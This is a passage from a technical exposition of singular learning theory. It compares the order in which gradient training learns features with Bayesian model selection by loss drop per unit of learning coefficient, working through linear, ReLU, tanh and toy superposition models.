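Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains both in terms of volume. Let K(w) be the amount by which the expected loss at w exceeds its minimum, and let v(ε) be the prior probability of all weights with K(w) ≤ ε. For small ε,

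v(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant. With n data points, weights contribute substantially to the evidence only if nK(w) is at most about one. The evidence is therefore roughly exp(−nL(w₀)) v(1/n), and taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's formula. If m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, accordingly describe λ as the number of bits needed to specify weights that are half as far from the optimum, measured by the loss.

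In a regular model, where a single setting of the weights is optimal and the loss curves upward from it in every direction, λ is half the number of weights and m is 1. These values give the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard tool for choosing between statistical models. The table compares two regular losses with a singular one, for weights spread evenly between −1 and 1.

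| Excess loss | λ | m | Share of weights with excess loss below 10⁻⁴ | Below 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| a² + b² | 1 | 1 | 0.0079% | 0.000079% |
| a²b² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.79% |

The loss a²b² is zero on both axes, so it has far more near-optimal weights than a² + b². The exact share of weights with loss at most ε is √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), where the logarithm appears because the axes cross.

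The learning coefficient λ also determines the approximate prediction error. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the expected divergence of the posterior-averaged predictions from that distribution is about λ/n.

The formula can work well at modest sample sizes in small models. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, tested it on a mixture of two normal distributions with unknown means and mixing weight. They simulated 200 data sets at each of several sample sizes from 50 to 100 and measured how the evidence fell with log n. For data from a mixture, the slope gave λ = 1.49 (the theoretical value is 1.5). For data from a single normal distribution, it gave λ = 0.81 (the theoretical value is 0.75).

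The LessWrong post *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it* argues that, even in a clean singular model, the formula applies only once the number of data points is roughly exponential in the model's size. Convergence is already slow for the loss a²b², where the exponent measured from the volume should approach 0.5 but is only 0.41 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.47 at ε = 10⁻¹².

### When a feature is worth its price

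Suppose that adding a feature lowers the loss by ΔL and raises the learning coefficient by Δλ. We call Δλ the price of the feature. If we keep only the two largest terms of the free energy, the feature is worth adding when nΔL > Δλ log n, or

n / log n > Δλ / ΔL.

For n ≥ 3, the left-hand side increases with n, so the feature becomes worthwhile at a critical sample size and remains so. Features are independent if their loss drops ΔL and their increases in λ, Δλ, both add up. Each independent feature has its own critical sample size, and as n grows, the features enter the model in decreasing order of ΔL/Δλ, the loss drop per unit of λ.

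For example, suppose feature A lowers the loss by 0.05 and carries a penalty of 1.5 log n, while feature B lowers it by 0.02 and carries a penalty of 0.5 log n. B enters the model at about n = 120 data points and A at about 150, even though A lowers the loss more. Doubling the noise level σ divides both loss drops by four, which delays B to about 650 data points and A to about 800. The order stays the same because the noise affects both features equally. If A and B belonged to different outputs with different noise levels, the order could change. The targets in the earlier sections mostly contain no noise, so applying the rule to them requires choosing a value for σ.

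Chen, Lau and colleagues tested such a prediction in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). Their network compresses six numbers, only one of which is non-zero at a time, into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each number has a weight vector in the plane, and in the solutions they studied, these vectors form regular polygons. Moving from a pentagon to a hexagon lets the network represent the sixth number, and the loss falls from 0.06874 to 0.04819. The move also fixes three previously free weights, so λ rises from 7 to 8.5.

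The exchange rule predicts the transition at about 445 data points. Chen and colleagues also included a constant of 2.75 because the hexagon's larger weights are less probable under the prior. This raised the prediction to 601. In samples from the posterior, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 data points. However, their stated probability model multiplies the squared error by one half, a factor their loss omits. With that factor, the prediction would be about 1,320, so it matches the samples only if the sampler omitted the factor too.

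### Solutions that are never the best choice

When features are not independent, the posterior can skip some of them. The table shows three made-up solutions, or phases, with an alternative version of B. The free energies include only the terms nL and λ log n.

| Phase | λ | Loss | F at n = 100 | F at n = 300 | F at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.05 | 9.6 | 20.7 | 56.9 |
| B | 2 | 0.04 | 13.2 | 23.4 | 53.8 |
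| C | 3 | 0.01 | 14.8 | 20.1 | 30.7 |
| B with a lower loss | 2 | 0.02 | 11.2 | 17.4 | 33.8 |

When B's loss is 0.04, the posterior moves directly from A to C at n ≈ 280. B is never the best choice because it doesn't overtake A until n ≈ 650, and C overtakes B at n ≈ 170. If B's loss is 0.02 instead, B is the best choice from n ≈ 170 to n ≈ 650.

A plot of loss against λ shows why. Dividing the free energy by n gives L + λ (log n)/n, so phases with equal free energy lie on a line with slope −(log n)/n. The best phase is the first one this line touches as we move it up from below. As n grows, the line becomes flatter and touches the corners of the lower convex hull one after another, from left to right. The line from A to C passes through a loss of 0.03 at λ = 2, so B is a corner of the hull only if its loss is below 0.03.

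Chen and colleagues state the same condition in terms of slopes. Along any sequence of Bayesian transitions, each step in the plot must be less steep than the one before. If a feature that lowers the loss little per unit of added complexity is a prerequisite for one that lowers it much more, the posterior shifts to solutions with both features at once.

### The price of one neuron

We now write the linear neuron from the first section as f(x) = uvx, with target βx and noise variance 1. The excess loss is ½(uv − β)².

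If β is not zero, the optimal weights form a smooth curve, uv = β. The excess loss grows with the squared distance from the curve, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. If β = 0, the excess loss is ½u²v², which again gives λ = 1/2, but with m = 2. The complexity terms of the free energy are therefore

- ½ log n if β is not zero;
- ½ log n − log log n if β = 0.

The learning coefficient is the same in both cases, so by our definition the feature has a price of zero. A non-zero β adds only the log log n term, which is 1.9 for a thousand data points and 2.6 for a million. This term is too small for the exchange rule to capture.

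The result changes if we remove the neuron from the model. A model that always outputs zero has no weights and λ = 0, so adding the neuron increases the penalty by ½ log n. If all the neurons stay in a diagonal linear network with d uncorrelated inputs, λ is d/2 regardless of how many coefficients are non-zero. If we instead compare networks that contain only selected neurons, each neuron adds 1/2 to λ. Because this increase is the same for every neuron, the neurons enter in order of how much they reduce the loss.

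For a quadratic neuron u(vx)² with one input, the excess loss is proportional to u²v⁴ when the target is zero. This gives λ = 1/4, and a non-zero target again gives 1/2. Learning the feature therefore raises λ by 1/4 compared with keeping the neuron and having it compute zero, and by 1/2 compared with deleting the neuron. The quadratic neuron's loss is flatter around zero than the linear neuron's, so more of the prior lies near the zero function.

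### The price of each rank in a linear network

The learning coefficient of a fully connected linear network depends on its width H, its numbers of inputs M and outputs N, and the rank r of the true linear map. Aoyagi and Watanabe derived the formula in 2005, in work on reduced-rank regression. As Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, present it, the main case is

λ = MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8,

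plus 1/8 if M + N + H + r is odd. The multiplicity is 2 if that sum is odd and 1 if it is even. This case applies when M + r ≤ N + H, N + r ≤ M + H and H + r ≤ M + N. Otherwise simpler formulas apply, such as MN/2 when H + r exceeds M + N.

Liu and Suzuki also checked one value numerically. For three inputs, four outputs, width 3 and true rank 3, the formula gives λ = 6, and an estimate from posterior samples gave 6.33.

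For three inputs and three outputs, the learning coefficients are as follows.

| Width | True rank 0 | True rank 1 | True rank 2 | True rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | | |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | | |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The bottom row describes one network on four kinds of data. Its 18 weights would give λ = 9 in a regular model, but λ is never above 4.5, half the number of entries in a 3 × 3 matrix. The first two ranks each add 0.5 to λ. The third leaves λ unchanged but lowers the multiplicity from 2 to 1, which adds only log log n to the free energy.

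The diagonal of the table describes networks that are just wide enough for the true map. With i neurons, λ is i(M + N − i)/2, half the dimension of the set of matrices of rank i. The first, second and third ranks now add 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 to λ. Drton and Plummer's table for three inputs and five outputs shows a similar contrast. Each rank adds 1 to λ in a network of width 3, but along the diagonal the three ranks add 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5.

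A column of the table compares networks of different widths on the same data. If the true rank is 1, a network of width 3 has λ = 4 and one of width 1 has λ = 2.5. Both networks fit the data, so the comparison depends only on the difference of 1.5. BIC would penalize the extra width by 2, because it uses the diagonal values of 4.5 and 2.5. Drton and Plummer identify this excess penalty as the reason BIC tends to choose ranks that are too small.

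They also point out that choosing the rank requires λ, which depends on the true rank. Their criterion resolves this circularity by averaging over the possible true ranks, with weights that depend on the data.

### ReLU, tanh and modular addition

Watanabe's theorem requires the log-likelihood to be an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. The kink in the ReLU breaks this condition. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, therefore prove an upper bound instead. If a smaller ReLU network generated the data and the inputs are bounded, the average free energy is at most

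nS + ½(number of parameters in the smaller network) log n + constant,

where S is the entropy of the data. Extra neurons and layers do not raise the coefficient of log n. For example, a large negative bias can switch off a spare neuron on every input, and its other weights are then free to vary.

For a two-layer network with ten inputs, one output and biases, each neuron in the smaller network adds 12 parameters and raises the upper bound by 6. The true values may lie well below their upper bounds, so the difference between two bounds doesn't establish how much a neuron adds to the true value. In *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, Aoyagi (2025) derives learning coefficients for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Aoyagi calls these three-layer networks, counting the input as a layer.

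Suppose the data consist of repeated noisy measurements of the labels at p orthogonal inputs, and a new ReLU neuron fits k of them while staying strictly inactive on the rest. The neuron's responses to the k inputs can vary independently, so fitting them imposes k separate constraints. Each constraint adds 1/2 to λ, so fitting the group increases λ by k/2 compared with leaving the neuron out. It also lowers the loss by the sum of the group's squared labels divided by 2pσ². The loss drop per unit of λ is therefore proportional to the mean squared label in the group, whatever the group's size.

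*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) describes a bound on λ for smooth activations as a shopping problem. Each input weight of a spare neuron adds one unit of money to the budget. The items for sale are the terms in the activation's power series, and a term of degree s costs s units. The number of output weights limits the number of purchases. The spare neurons' contribution to λ is half the number of items the budget can buy within that limit, counting fractions of items.

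For a network with four tanh neurons, one input and one output, Kurumadani's bound gives λ = 1 when the target is zero. The series of tanh contains the terms z, z³, z⁵ and so on. The bound counts the first two terms because their degrees, 1 and 3, add up to the number of neurons, and these two terms give λ = 1. If the target contains a tanh neuron, spare neurons can also duplicate it, which lowers the bound further. As the number of neurons in the target rises from 0 to 4, λ takes the values 1, 1.67, 2.5, 3.25 and 4, which agree with Aoyagi's earlier exact results for this case. Each further neuron in the target raises λ by between 0.67 and 0.83 in the four-neuron network, but by 1 if we compare networks without spare neurons.

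The bound is not always exact. For the 3 × 3 linear network of width 3 with a target of zero, it gives 4.5, while the exact value is 3.5. For polynomial activations, the theorem covers only a target of zero and assumes that different products of the inputs are linearly independent. One-hot encodings violate this assumption because the product of two different entries is always zero.

It is therefore still unknown how much a frequency adds to the local λ in modular addition. Levine lists a related open problem, which is whether every exact solution with the smallest local λ uses a single frequency per neuron, as trained networks do. The smallest interesting case has p = 5 and nine quadratic neurons.

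### Minima and saddles

The local learning coefficient of a solution w* measures the volume of near-optimal weights around it. Lau and colleagues, who introduced it as a practical measure, define it in a ball where no other weights have a lower loss than w*. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) repeat this condition. The saddles near which training plateaus violate it, because they have lower-loss weights nearby. The volume of weights whose loss is at most ε above the saddle's therefore does not shrink to zero with ε, so it does not define a learning coefficient λ.

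For the linear neuron with β = 1, the loss at the saddle u = v = 0 is ½. Within a distance of 0.1 from the saddle, the product uv can reach 0.005, which lowers the loss by about 0.005. With 10,000 data points, the likelihood at that point is about e⁵⁰ times as high as at the saddle, while a complexity term of ½ log n changes the evidence by a factor of only 100. The evidence in the ball of radius 0.1 therefore comes almost entirely from near its edge, and the shape of the loss at the saddle hardly matters. The values λ = 1/2 and m = 2 at the origin apply to data with β = 0, for which the origin is a minimum.

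Levine therefore lists defining a suitable quantity for saddles as an open problem, and suggests measuring the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. In the example, these are the weights with |uv| below about ε. Their volume shrinks like ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1 at the saddle. At the minimum λ is 1/2, so this measure would fall as the neuron learns its feature.

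The exponent at a saddle also cannot measure how many features a larger network has learned. Near any saddle, a surface of points with the same loss as the saddle separates higher-loss weights from lower-loss weights. The loss changes at most in proportion to distance, so all points within a distance of order ε from this surface have a loss within order ε of the saddle's. The volume of such points is therefore at least of order ε, and the exponent is at most 1 at every saddle. By comparison, λ is 4.5 at the final minimum of the 3 × 3 linear network.

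Numerical estimates of λ have the same problem. The usual estimator samples weights around w* and multiplies their average excess loss by n/log n. If the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than w*, the average can fall below zero. Chen and colleagues obtained negative values at very degenerate solutions, although they attribute these to the sampler's settings.

Comparing nested models avoids the saddles. In the linear networks that Martin and colleagues study, the function at each plateau is also the best fit of a network with just enough neurons for the modes learned so far. The saddle in the wide network therefore corresponds to a minimum in the narrow one, where the learning coefficient λ is well defined. For a 3 × 3 target of rank 3, λ is 0, 2.5, 4 and 4.5 for networks of width 0, 1, 2 and 3.

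A width is the best choice at some sample size only if it lies on the lower convex hull of loss plotted against complexity penalty. A mode of strength s lowers the loss by s²/(2σ²), and each further neuron adds a smaller penalty than the one before. For every width to be the best choice at some sample size, the second mode must therefore have less than 77 percent of the first one's strength, and the third less than 58 percent of the second's. With strengths of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, Bayesian selection moves straight from width 0 to width 3.

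These calculations compare separate posteriors, each with its own prior. They do not describe regions of the wide network's posterior, since that network's prior gives zero probability to weights that are exactly zero. To compare two regions of one posterior, as Chen and colleagues do with the pentagon and the hexagon, we need a minimum in each. A linear network of width 3 has no such minimum at rank 1 or 2 when the target has rank 3.

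When n is small enough, a wide network can still behave as if the target had a lower rank. While n times a mode's loss drop is far below one, that mode is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the free energy approximately follows the formula for the lower rank. As n grows and the modes become detectable, the λ values in the bottom row of the table apply: 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 4.5. The complexity penalty for a mode therefore depends on whether the neuron that would learn it is already part of the model. Neither set of penalties necessarily describes gradient training, and Wang and Murfet call the link between stochastic gradient descent and the posterior a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

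## Whether activation order follows loss reduction per feature

Gradient flow would add features in the Bayesian order, by loss drop per unit of the learning coefficient λ, if four premises held:

1. The dormant neuron with the largest accumulated utility activates first.
2. A feature with higher utility lowers the loss more.
3. All features have the same price, so each adds the same amount to λ.
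4. Training time plays the role of sample size, so a feature that needs more data to be worth its price also appears later in training.

If utility determines which neuron activates and also increases with the loss drop, the network learns features in decreasing order of loss drop. If each feature also adds the same amount to λ, this matches the order of loss drop per unit of λ, which is the order in which independent features enter a Bayesian model as the sample grows. The last premise connects the growing sample to a single training run. The conclusion can still be true if premises are false, because two errors can cancel.

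### Unequal activation thresholds

Accumulated utility determines which neuron activates first only if all neurons have the same threshold. For κ = 2 they do, in rescaled time and in the limit of small α, but for κ = 3 a neuron with lower utility can activate first because its initial norm is larger. The posterior does not depend on any initial weights, so random differences in initialization cannot change the Bayesian order.

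The best reply is that many neurons compete for each feature in a wide network, which makes such reversals rarer without ruling them out.

Adding neurons does not help when the features themselves have different leading orders. In Kunin and colleagues' formulas, the threshold grows like log(1/α) for κ = 2 but like 1/α for κ = 3. Suppose a network has a linear neuron that receives x₁ and a quadratic neuron that receives x₂, the inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the target is x₁ + 100x₂². The linear feature lowers the loss by 0.5 and the quadratic one by 15,000. If both neurons start in their best directions with norm α, they activate at the following times.

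| α | Linear neuron | Quadratic neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 29 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 2,887 |

The order reverses at α ≈ 0.00036. As α goes to zero, any feature with κ = 2 eventually precedes every feature with κ = 3, however much more the κ = 3 feature lowers the loss. Differences in how much each neuron adds to λ do not explain this, because every neuron adds 1/2. One can object that nobody trains with vanishing weights, and the order does follow the loss drops at α = 0.01. But the order still depends on α, which has no counterpart in the exchange rule.

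Something similar happens when features differ in the number of inputs they combine. Levine cites a proof by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz that two-layer networks train in stages when the target depends on only a few inputs. The wait before each stage depends on the "leap complexity", a measure of how many inputs the network must combine at once. Town and colleagues point out that the proof relies on a specific, nonstandard activation function and training algorithm.

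### Growth from earlier plateaus

Even with equal thresholds, accumulated utility can rank neurons differently from current utility. The loss drop depends on the residual at activation, while accumulated utility also reflects earlier residuals. This is why neuron B activated before C in the four-point ReLU example, although C lowered the loss more.

The effect can be large. Suppose one neuron in a diagonal linear network has accumulated 90 percent of the utility it needs to activate, and another has accumulated none because its input was uncorrelated with the residual until the last drop in loss. The first neuron still activates first as long as the second's current utility is less than ten times its own. With inputs of equal variance, the loss drop grows with the square of the utility, so the network may learn the second feature later even though it would lower the loss almost a hundred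 times as much.

The posterior has no such memory. For a given data set, it does not matter which solution a smaller data set would have favoured.

However, memory changes the order only if a drop in the loss alters the utility of the remaining features. If the features are independent, each dormant neuron accumulates utility at a constant rate, so the neuron with the highest rate is always ahead. The exchange rule also gives a simple order only for independent features, so memory does not affect the simplest comparisons.

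### Where utility and loss drop agree

In three of the settings that Kunin and colleagues analyse, a single quantity determines both the highest utility and the loss drop.

| Setting | Highest utility | Loss drop |
|---|---|---|
| Linear network, uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, mode of strength s | s/2 | s²/2 |
| Linear attention, component of variance γ | Nγ²/(3√3) | Nγ²/(2(T + (N + 1)γ)) |
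| Modular addition, frequency with coefficient x̂ₖ | proportional to \|x̂ₖ\|³ | \|x̂ₖ\|²/p |

N is the number of examples in a prompt, and T is the sum of the input variances. In each row, both expressions increase with the same quantity, so they rank the features identically. For fully connected linear networks with general inputs, Conjecture 4.1 also predicts successively smaller drops in loss, but gradient flow can depart from the conjecture when the singular values and eigenvalues rank the modes differently.

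To get the Bayesian order from these rankings, we still have to assume that, at any stage, each remaining mode would raise the learning coefficient by the same amount. This holds in linear networks because the coefficient depends on the rank of the map the network has to learn, not on which modes make up the map. The increase changes from one rank to the next, which affects whether the posterior adds several modes at once but not which mode is best to add next.

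The assumption holds for linear attention for the same reason. The heads affect the prediction only through the sum of their products V Q Kᵀ, and each new component raises the rank of this sum by one.

For modular addition, nobody has calculated how much network capacity each frequency requires, but a symmetry settles part of the question when p is prime. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant modulo p preserves addition and turns one frequency into another. If the encoding contains every frequency, this operation also maps the weights that produce one frequency onto the weights that produce another. All frequencies therefore require the same capacity when learned first. The capacity required for later frequencies could still depend on which ones the network has already learned.

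The symmetry argument does not cover the experiment with p = 20, whose encoding contained only three frequencies, so it is an assumption there that each frequency carries the same Bayesian penalty. The penalties need not be exactly equal for the result to hold. The loss drops were 5, 1.25 and 0.3125, so the Bayesian order would differ only if a frequency's penalty were less than a quarter of the previous one's.

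### Rescaling an input

When inputs differ in size, a feature with higher utility can reduce the loss less. This happens in the earlier example of a diagonal linear network whose two uncorrelated inputs have variances 4 and 1 and coefficients 1 and 3. Each neuron's initial gradient is its input's variance times its coefficient, and the neuron activates at a rescaled time of one over that gradient.

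| | Variance | Coefficient | Gradient | Activation time | Loss drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Second input | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 4.5 |
| First input, halved | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |

In the original units, the network learns the less useful feature first. If we divide the first input by 2, its coefficient doubles and the network can represent the same functions as before. Learning each feature still reduces the loss by the same amount, but the gradient for the first input falls from 4 to 2, so the network learns the second feature first. A change of units, such as from metres to feet, can therefore reverse the learning order.

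The exchange rule gives the same order in both units. Each neuron adds 1/2 to λ compared with a network without it. With noise of standard deviation 10, the second feature's loss reduction begins to outweigh the penalty for the larger λ at about 41 data points, and the first feature's does so at about 120. These thresholds are the same before and after the rescaling.

A Bayesian prior also favours features on large inputs, because they need smaller weights. A standard normal prior penalizes a neuron's two weights by half their sum of squares, which is at least |β| if their product is β. In the original units, this adds a penalty of 1 for the first feature and 3 for the second. If we include only this part of the constant terms in the free energy, the critical sample sizes become about 180 for the first feature and 120 for the second, so the prior narrows the gap but does not reverse the order.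 The prior's influence also fades as the sample grows, whereas the effect of input size on gradient flow does not.

A stronger reply is that practitioners usually rescale their inputs to equal variance before training, which makes the premise true in a diagonal network with uncorrelated inputs. In other networks, the same remedy would require the candidate neurons to have outputs of equal mean square at unit norm, because the loss reduction from a single neuron is U²/(2E[f²]). We can't rescale nonlinear features in advance, because the hidden layer has not yet formed them.

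### Features with different prices

On orthogonal data, a ReLU neuron that fits k points adds k/2 to λ, so fitting a larger group increases λ more. Suppose there are five points and the noise variance is 1. One neuron fits a single point with label 3, and another fits the remaining four points, each with label 2.

| Points covered | Activation time | Loss drop | Price | Loss drop per unit of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
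| One, with label 3 | 1.67 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Four, with label 2 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.8 |

Gradient flow first activates the neuron with four points, which has the higher utility and the larger loss drop, so this example satisfies the first two premises. But Bayesian selection fits the single point first, because that point gives more than twice the loss reduction per unit of complexity.

This example is more extreme than a typical random start. Each neuron initially covers about half of the points whose labels have its sign. With 64 positive labels, most neurons with positive output weights cover between 28 and 36 of them. Because these counts are similar, the neuron that reduces the loss most is usually close to the most efficient one. The differences matter more on later plateaus, when only a few unfitted points remain and one neuron may cover four of them while another covers one.

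Differences in λ between features can also make the two orders more alike. Marchetti and colleagues found that networks learn the sign representation of D₃, the symmetry group of the triangle, before the two-dimensional one, although the two-dimensional one lowers the loss four times as much. The sign representation assigns one number to each group element, and the two-dimensional one assigns four. If λ were proportional to these counts, both representations would lower the loss by the same amount per unit of λ. Nobody has calculated their actual λ values, so it is unknown whether this case agrees with the Bayesian order.

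### Training time and sample size

The comparison also requires a link between training time and sample size. Gradient flow on a fixed loss has a constant sample size, or an infinite one if the loss averages over the whole input distribution, yet it learns features one at a time. A fixed sample already determines which features the posterior contains, and with unlimited data the posterior contains every feature that lowers the loss.

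Random noise provides the most direct connection between gradient training and the Bayesian posterior. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes training that follows the gradient, shrinks the weights slightly and adds constant random noise. After enough time, the weights follow a Bayesian posterior. With less noise, this posterior concentrates more sharply on low-loss weights, as it does with more data. To follow the Bayesian sequence, one would therefore start with strong noise and reduce it slowly enough for the weights to settle at each level.

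*Phase Transitions in Attention* points out that the order in which noise goes to zero and training time goes to infinity matters. Gradient flow has no noise from the start, which corresponds to taking the noise to zero first, so the weights can get stuck in a local minimum. They can't get stuck if training time goes to infinity at each noise level before the noise goes to zero, a procedure that gives the posterior.

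Mini-batch noise does not make training sample from the posterior. In the model from *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, the noise along a mode vanishes when the mode is at zero and when the network has fully learned it, but sampling from the posterior requires noise at both points.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the hypothesis that training samples from the Bayesian posterior "likely false for real-world neural networks". Stochastic gradient descent may not run long enough to explore the posterior, and its distribution is not Bayesian on small scales. The paper prefers a weaker hypothesis, that the optimizer selects among low-loss weights reasonably fairly relative to the prior. This could explain which solution training ends with, but it does not imply that the network learns features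 in any particular order.

Other work relates stochastic gradient descent more closely to Bayesian inference. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) describes the late stages of stochastic gradient descent as diffusion through a porous landscape whose geometry depends on the learning coefficient, and reports experiments that support this description. Levine cites work by Khan and Rue that derives stochastic gradient descent and other optimizers as approximations of a single Bayesian rule. Neither result covers the early plateaus of a network whose weights start near zero.

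The argument about order does not need such a close match, however. It is enough that features which need more data also take more time. In a diagonal linear network with uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, a feature of strength s activates at t = 1/s and becomes worth its price when n/log n = σ²/s². These formulas combine into

n / log n = σ²t².

With σ = 10, this gives the following values.

| Strength | Activation time | Critical sample size |
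|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 650 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 3,200 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 15,400 |

A single conversion between training time and sample size therefore works for every feature in this network. In modular addition with equal prices, the wait is proportional to 1/|x̂ₖ|³ if the dormant neurons have equal norms, and the critical value of n/log n is proportional to 1/|x̂ₖ|², so n/log n grows like t^(2/3) instead. In the example with variances 4 and 1, no increasing conversion exists, because the feature that needs more data takes less time. Training time can replace sample size only where both already put the features in the same order, so the premise adds no independent support for the claim.

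### Polygons in a toy model

Chen and colleagues made an early direct comparison of the two kinds of transition in a single network. They used the network from the previous section, which compresses six numbers into two dimensions. It computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2×6 matrix and b contains six biases. Each input has one non-zero number, with a random position and a random size between 0 and 1.

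Chen and colleagues proved that the gradient is zero when k columns of W form the corners of certain regular polygons and the other columns are zero. Variants of these critical points differ in their biases. In a variant marked with a plus sign, an unused column has a bias of 1/12, so the network always outputs 1/12 for that column's input, which is the input's average value. In a variant marked with a minus sign, one corner of a square has a bias so negative that its output is always zero. They list 18 families of these critical points, four of which matter most for the comparison.

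| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Square with one plus | about 5 (estimated) | 0.1042 |
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a plus | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The steps from the pentagon to the hexagon and from the pentagon to the pentagon with a plus each fix three free parameters, so both have the same penalty of 1.5. The hexagon represents the sixth number in its own direction, while the pentagon with a plus only outputs that number's average. The step to the hexagon therefore lowers the loss more, by 0.0206 compared with 0.0069.

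Chen and colleagues determined the Bayesian order from the posterior samples in which the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 data points. They drew samples for ten data sets at each size and classified each sample by its number of corners and positive biases. The classification became increasingly uncertain below about 400 data points.

To study the training order, Chen and colleagues ran stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 data points in batches of 20. One set of runs started near a square, and 400 others started from posterior samples for 100 data points. The loss plateaued at the values of the known critical points. Each time the loss dropped, the estimated learning coefficient rose sharply, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". One sequence went from a degenerate square to the square with one plus, then to the pentagon, and then to the pentagon with a plus.

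Chen and colleagues never observed the step from the pentagon to the hexagon during training. They suggest that the two solutions may be far apart or separated by a high barrier, or that the step may be improbable. Training instead took the other step from the pentagon, which raises λ by the same amount but lowers the loss by only a third as much. This contradicts the idea that the next feature learned is the one with the largest loss drop per unit of λ.

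The pentagon with a plus is never the best Bayesian choice either. By the free energy formula, it ranks behind the plain pentagon below about 1,590 data points and behind the hexagon above about 200. Training time also did not act as sample size, since training paused at squares and pentagons even though the hexagon has the highest posterior probability at the 1,000 data points used.

Chen and colleagues propose the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, which is weaker than the four-premise argument. Under this hypothesis, whenever training moves from one solution to another, the second solution's posterior probability overtakes the first's at some sample size. A third solution may have a higher posterior probability than both. The hypothesis also allows Bayesian transitions that training never makes, such as the one to the hexagon. Of the eight transitions they observed in training, six appear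 to satisfy the hypothesis. The other two involve very degenerate squares, where the predicted sample sizes are so small that the formula is unreliable.

They also found that the loss drop per unit of λ shrank with every step along each observed path, as it must in a sequence of Bayesian transitions if the constant terms are negligible. The step from the square with one plus to the pentagon lowered the loss by about 0.018 per unit of λ, and the next step lowered it by 0.005. The corresponding critical sample sizes are about 380 and 1,590. The steps in training therefore came in the Bayesian order, although training did not always take the best step available.

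This evidence is a limited test of AGF. The weights did not start near zero, so the network had no dormant neurons in AGF's sense. Transitions were also uncommon in the runs that started near a square. In an appendix with 30 random seeds, seven runs had a transition. Many of the learning coefficients are estimates, some made at critical points where the estimator works poorly.

### The "Opposing staircases" problem

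Levine turned the pattern into a mathematical problem in September 2026, under the name "Opposing staircases". The setting is a deep linear network, f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₁x, which gradient flow trains on uncorrelated inputs of unit variance. On each plateau, the network is near a saddle at which it has learned only the k strongest modes. The problem has three parts:

1. Define a suitable measure of local complexity at the k-th saddle, where the usual learning coefficient does not exist.
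2. Calculate this measure for the deep linear network.
3. Prove or refute that it rises as gradient flow descends from one saddle to the next.

Levine's candidate measure, the volume exponent from the previous section, never exceeds 1 at a saddle, so it cannot count the modes a larger network has learned. As a first check, Levine suggests running the usual estimator of the local learning coefficient along a simulated staircase, although the estimates at a saddle may not approximate a well-defined quantity.

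If we instead use the learning coefficient of a network just wide enough for k modes, the answer is yes, because that coefficient is k(M + N − k)/2 at any depth, which increases with every mode up to the full rank. But this answer applies to a series of narrower networks and doesn't describe the shape of the loss around the wide network's saddles, which is the subject of the problem.

A proof that complexity rises would not establish the learning order either. A network that learned its weakest mode first would still gain one rank at each loss drop, so its complexity would rise in the same steps. To compare the order with Bayesian selection, we also need the size of each loss drop.

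Levine's own illustration of a staircase has four modes with strengths 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85. Gradient flow learns them one by one if the initial weights are small enough, but with four inputs and four outputs, Bayesian selection among the narrower networks goes from none to four in a single step. The learning coefficients λ for one to four modes are 3.5, 6, 7.5 and 8, so the loss drop per unit of λ is highest when all four modes are added together. Bayesian selection would pass through every rank only if the network had at least 24 inputs and outputs in total.

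### Later tests in transformers and reinforcement learning

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses the trade-off between loss and complexity to explain why a solution appears during training and later disappears. The transformers learn to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. They first behave like ridge regression, a general statistical method, and then specialize in the problems in their training set. The paper proposes that the general solution has a higher loss but lower complexity, so training favors it early and the specialized solution later. It presents the link between Bayesian sample size and training time as a qualitative similarity. Because it compares two solutions, it does not test the order in which a network learns several available features.

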